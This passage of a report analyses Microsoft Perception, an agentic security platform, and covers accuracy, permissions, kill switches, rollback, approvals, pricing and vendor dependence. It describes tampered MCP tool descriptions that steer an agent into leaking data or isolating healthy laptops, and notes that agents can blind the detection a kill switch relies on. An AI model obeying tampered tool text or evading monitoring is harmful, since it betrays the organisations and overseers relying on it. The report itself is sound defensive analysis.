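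The Triage Agent can make such mistakes and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose it judges 800 alerts, eight of which are real attacks. If it is right about 99% of the harmless alerts and 90% of the attacks, its overall accuracy is about 98.9%, yet it misses roughly one attack in ten. A customer could estimate how many attacks it misses by having analysts recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts.

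Excessive permissions are another concern. Forrester wants customers to limit each agent separately, so that investigators can trace every action and no agent can do something irreversible. It cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what to avoid. Microsoft's design addresses this concern well, since each agent has an identity and, by default, only the access it needs. It is less clear how well this works in a large company, where someone has to decide what every agent needs in every department.

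Even an agent with narrow permissions can misuse them. TechRepublic recalled Microsoft's warning about the descriptions agents use to learn what an MCP tool does. An attacker who tampers with a description can steer an authorised agent into disclosing data or taking unintended actions, and each request will look legitimate. For example, an agent allowed to isolate infected laptops might isolate healthy ones.

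In October, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reported new features in Perception and in Microsoft 365 E7, one of Microsoft's business subscriptions. The features assess the risk of each agent and can block it from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down.

Shutting down an agent is the weakest of these protections. In November Montenegro argued that a kill switch acts late, stops the whole agent and depends on detection that agents can blind. He concluded that companies have to limit what an agent may do. This is persuasive when agents make repairs. If a green agent wrongly changes 200 accounts before anyone shuts it down, the company still has to restore them.

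UNU asked what happens if an agent's recommendation is wrong and which mechanisms exist for rollback, or undoing a change. Microsoft's plan to begin with reversible actions partly answers this, because an administrator can reconnect an isolated laptop in moments. But a warehouse that prints its shipping labels from that laptop could still miss a day's deliveries. Microsoft's product page lists permissions, approvals and logs among the controls, but no general way to undo a repair. Repairs to code are easier to reverse because GitHub keeps the earlier version. For changes to accounts and settings, a customer should check that the record includes the old value.

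UNU also doubted that approvals would work under pressure, and advised customers to test them in realistic emergencies. Microsoft's own example shows how little time reviewers may have. A year earlier, a campaign using EvilTokens, a phishing kit that criminals can rent, took about 14 days. More recently, Microsoft saw comparable activity take 85 minutes and grow from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If a response needed three consecutive approvals of 20 minutes each, they would take an hour. Reviewers could go faster, but someone who receives 60 requests in an hour has one minute for each.

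The reviewer may not know the affected systems either. Many organisations pay an outside company, which Microsoft calls a partner, to run their security. Scott Woodgate, a general manager at Microsoft Security, told CRN that some partners watch for attacks but have not yet used what they learn to make repairs, and that Perception gives them the tools to do both. A partner's analyst might judge an attack expertly but not know that the backup software needs its account to stay logged in.

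Letting agents take some reversible steps on their own would relieve this pressure. It would make most sense where a delay would do much more harm than a mistake, such as isolating an ordinary employee's laptop during a fast attack. A server that runs a factory would be a poor choice, even though it is just as easy to reconnect.

### What Perception costs

Perception's price depends on use. At the launch, Microsoft said it would measure use in Security Compute Units, as it already did for Security Copilot. CRN reported that agents consume these units at different rates depending on how intensive their tasks are. Microsoft did not announce a price. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, wrote that Microsoft had indicated the price would be based on consumption, "which scales with the value provided".

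The number of units used depends more on the amount of work than on its value. Investigating fifty false alarms may use far more units than investigating one real attack, although the customer gains much less from it.

Customers can now pay as they go or sign up for an AI Flex Plan, a one- or three-year spending commitment that covers several of Microsoft's AI services. Administrators can open a cost estimator, and a dashboard shows spending by agent, playbook and user. But Microsoft's product page gives no rate and does not mention Security Compute Units, so an outsider cannot calculate a monthly bill.

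The nearest public figures are for Security Copilot, and they are old. Licensing School's *Azure AI Foundry Pricing Guide* gave a price, in an entry from around spring 2025, of $4 an hour for a unit that a customer reserves in advance and $6 for extra use. Microsoft recommended that new Security Copilot customers start with three units an hour. Over an average month of 730 hours, that would cost

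3 × $4 × 730 = $8,760

This is a rough guide to what Security Copilot cost at those rates. It is not an estimate for Perception, because customers reserved those units by the hour, whereas Perception's charges depend on what its agents consume.

To estimate the cost of Perception, a customer needs to know the price of a unit, the number of units each task uses and the number of tasks. Suppose a company has 10,000 alerts a month, the Triage Agent handles 8,000 of them and a unit costs $4. The table shows how much the monthly cost depends on the number of units used per alert. All these figures are hypothetical.

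| Units used per alert | Monthly cost of triage |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | $320 |
| 0.1 | $3,200 |
| 1 | $32,000 |

Deeper investigations and repairs would cost extra. The company could find its own rate by running the agent on a few hundred alerts, but a rate measured in a quiet week would be a poor guide to a busy one. Montenegro wondered whether bills would stay predictable once companies ran these agents at scale. An attack can produce a surge of alerts, so the bill may rise when the company is least able to turn the agents off.

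Microsoft lets customers set a budget and track their spending against it, but does not explain on its product page what happens when the budget runs out. Customers could lose the agents' help in the middle of an attack if the agents stop, or spend more than they budgeted if the agents keep running.

### Dependence on Microsoft

UNU warned that Perception could make customers more dependent on Microsoft. The integration that gives the agents so much information also makes it harder to switch to another company's products.

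Microsoft reduced this dependence somewhat in November by letting three of the blue agents use data from certain outside vendors, with more vendors to follow. But access to a vendor's data does not necessarily let Perception control that vendor's product. If a company uses another vendor's firewall, Perception might correctly identify the setting that needs to change but leave an employee to change it. TechRepublic advised companies with mixed systems to ask which actions, as well as which data, Perception supports outside Microsoft's products.

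The payment terms also favour staying with Microsoft. Customers can move money in an AI Flex Plan between Microsoft's services, but not to a competitor. The partners who advise them may also have a financial reason to recommend Microsoft. CRN reported in July that Microsoft had introduced a bonus for partners who replace certain competitors' products. Microsoft also pays partners for some projects involving Sentinel, and part of the payment depends on the customer's use reaching a target. CRN did not connect these incentives to Perception, but a customer who asks a partner about it should be aware of them.

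The added dependence may be a reasonable trade-off for a company that already uses Microsoft for logins, email and laptops. Forrester expects agents to get better results on a platform that gives them a more complete and consistent view of the organisation. Montenegro thought specialist products would survive where customers want depth and proof that a product works.

Microsoft is trying to avoid a similar dependence itself. In the week of the launch, it joined the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance, which supports models that anyone can download and run. Montenegro saw this as a way to weaken the pricing power of OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply Microsoft with models but also compete with it.

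### What changed in November

On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft renamed the system Microsoft Perception and announced its move from preview to general availability. *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026) presented the updates.

Four blue agents and the Recon Agent became generally available, while integrations and a feature called vulnerability shielding were in preview (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*). "Recon" is short for reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker gathers information about a target, so the Recon Agent is presumably a red agent. Vulnerability shielding probably protects a weak system until someone can repair it.

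Kovacs's summary does not mention any green agents, although Microsoft still describes them as part of Perception. Their absence suggests that finding and investigating threats had matured faster than repairing weaknesses, which would fit Microsoft's caution about repairs from the start.

High-impact actions also still required human approval, Daws (2026) reported in *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents*. In July, Montenegro had given isolating a machine as an example of what agents would soon do alone. In November, Microsoft described the Attack Investigation Agent as recommending that step. Some customers may be able to automate it, but Microsoft's announcement does not show that the more independent repairs planned for 2026 were available.

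The range of models grew, and Microsoft now lists its small MAI-Cyber-Flash family among Perception's own models, alongside larger general ones. It does not say which agents use which models. If blue agents use the small models, those models may need to be better at analysing malware than the first version was.

The new automatic triggers for playbooks let the agents handle several attacks at once, even at night. They also remove a chance for an analyst to notice that an investigation is unnecessary, so they could increase both speed and cost.

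### The results so far

The most specific result Microsoft has published for Perception is that the Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. This figure measures how many alerts the agent can judge, not how often it judges them correctly. The remaining 20% could also include many of the hardest cases, so analysts might save less than 80% of their time.

Microsoft also quoted Karsten Bode, a security architect at one customer, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD. He said that the agent covers many incidents and gives analysts "a helpful foundation" for faster and better decisions. His comment shows that a large company has found the agent useful, but he gave no numbers, and Microsoft had reason to choose a satisfied customer.

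Aarti Borkar, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, said in July that partners can resolve 60% to 70% of security incidents automatically, CRN reported. This figure does not measure Perception's results, because she gave it before the preview opened and said that her figures did not yet reflect the opportunity from agents. If the figure is accurate, Perception's agents have to improve on automation that already handles most incidents. Comparing them with analysts who do everything by hand would overstate their benefit.

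By early December, no customer or independent tester appears to have published figures on how quickly Perception gets weaknesses repaired, how many false alarms it raises or how often its changes cause harm. Perception had been generally available for less than three weeks, but some customers had used it since August. TechRepublic and UNU both suggested things to measure during the preview, and the table turns some of these into tests a customer could run.

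| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Does it find weaknesses that matter? | Compare its findings with past incidents and with the results of human red teams |
| How often are its verdicts wrong? | Have analysts judge a random sample of alerts without seeing the agent's verdict |
| Are its repairs sound? | Count the proposals that reviewers correct and the changes that someone later reverses |
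| Does it save time? | Compare similar cases with and without Perception, including the time people spend checking its work |
| Can the company recover from a mistake? | Approve a faulty change in a test system and time how long it takes to undo |

The comparison of times would be most reliable if the customer assigned cases to the two groups at random. Otherwise staff might give Perception the easier cases, and it would seem to save more time than it does.
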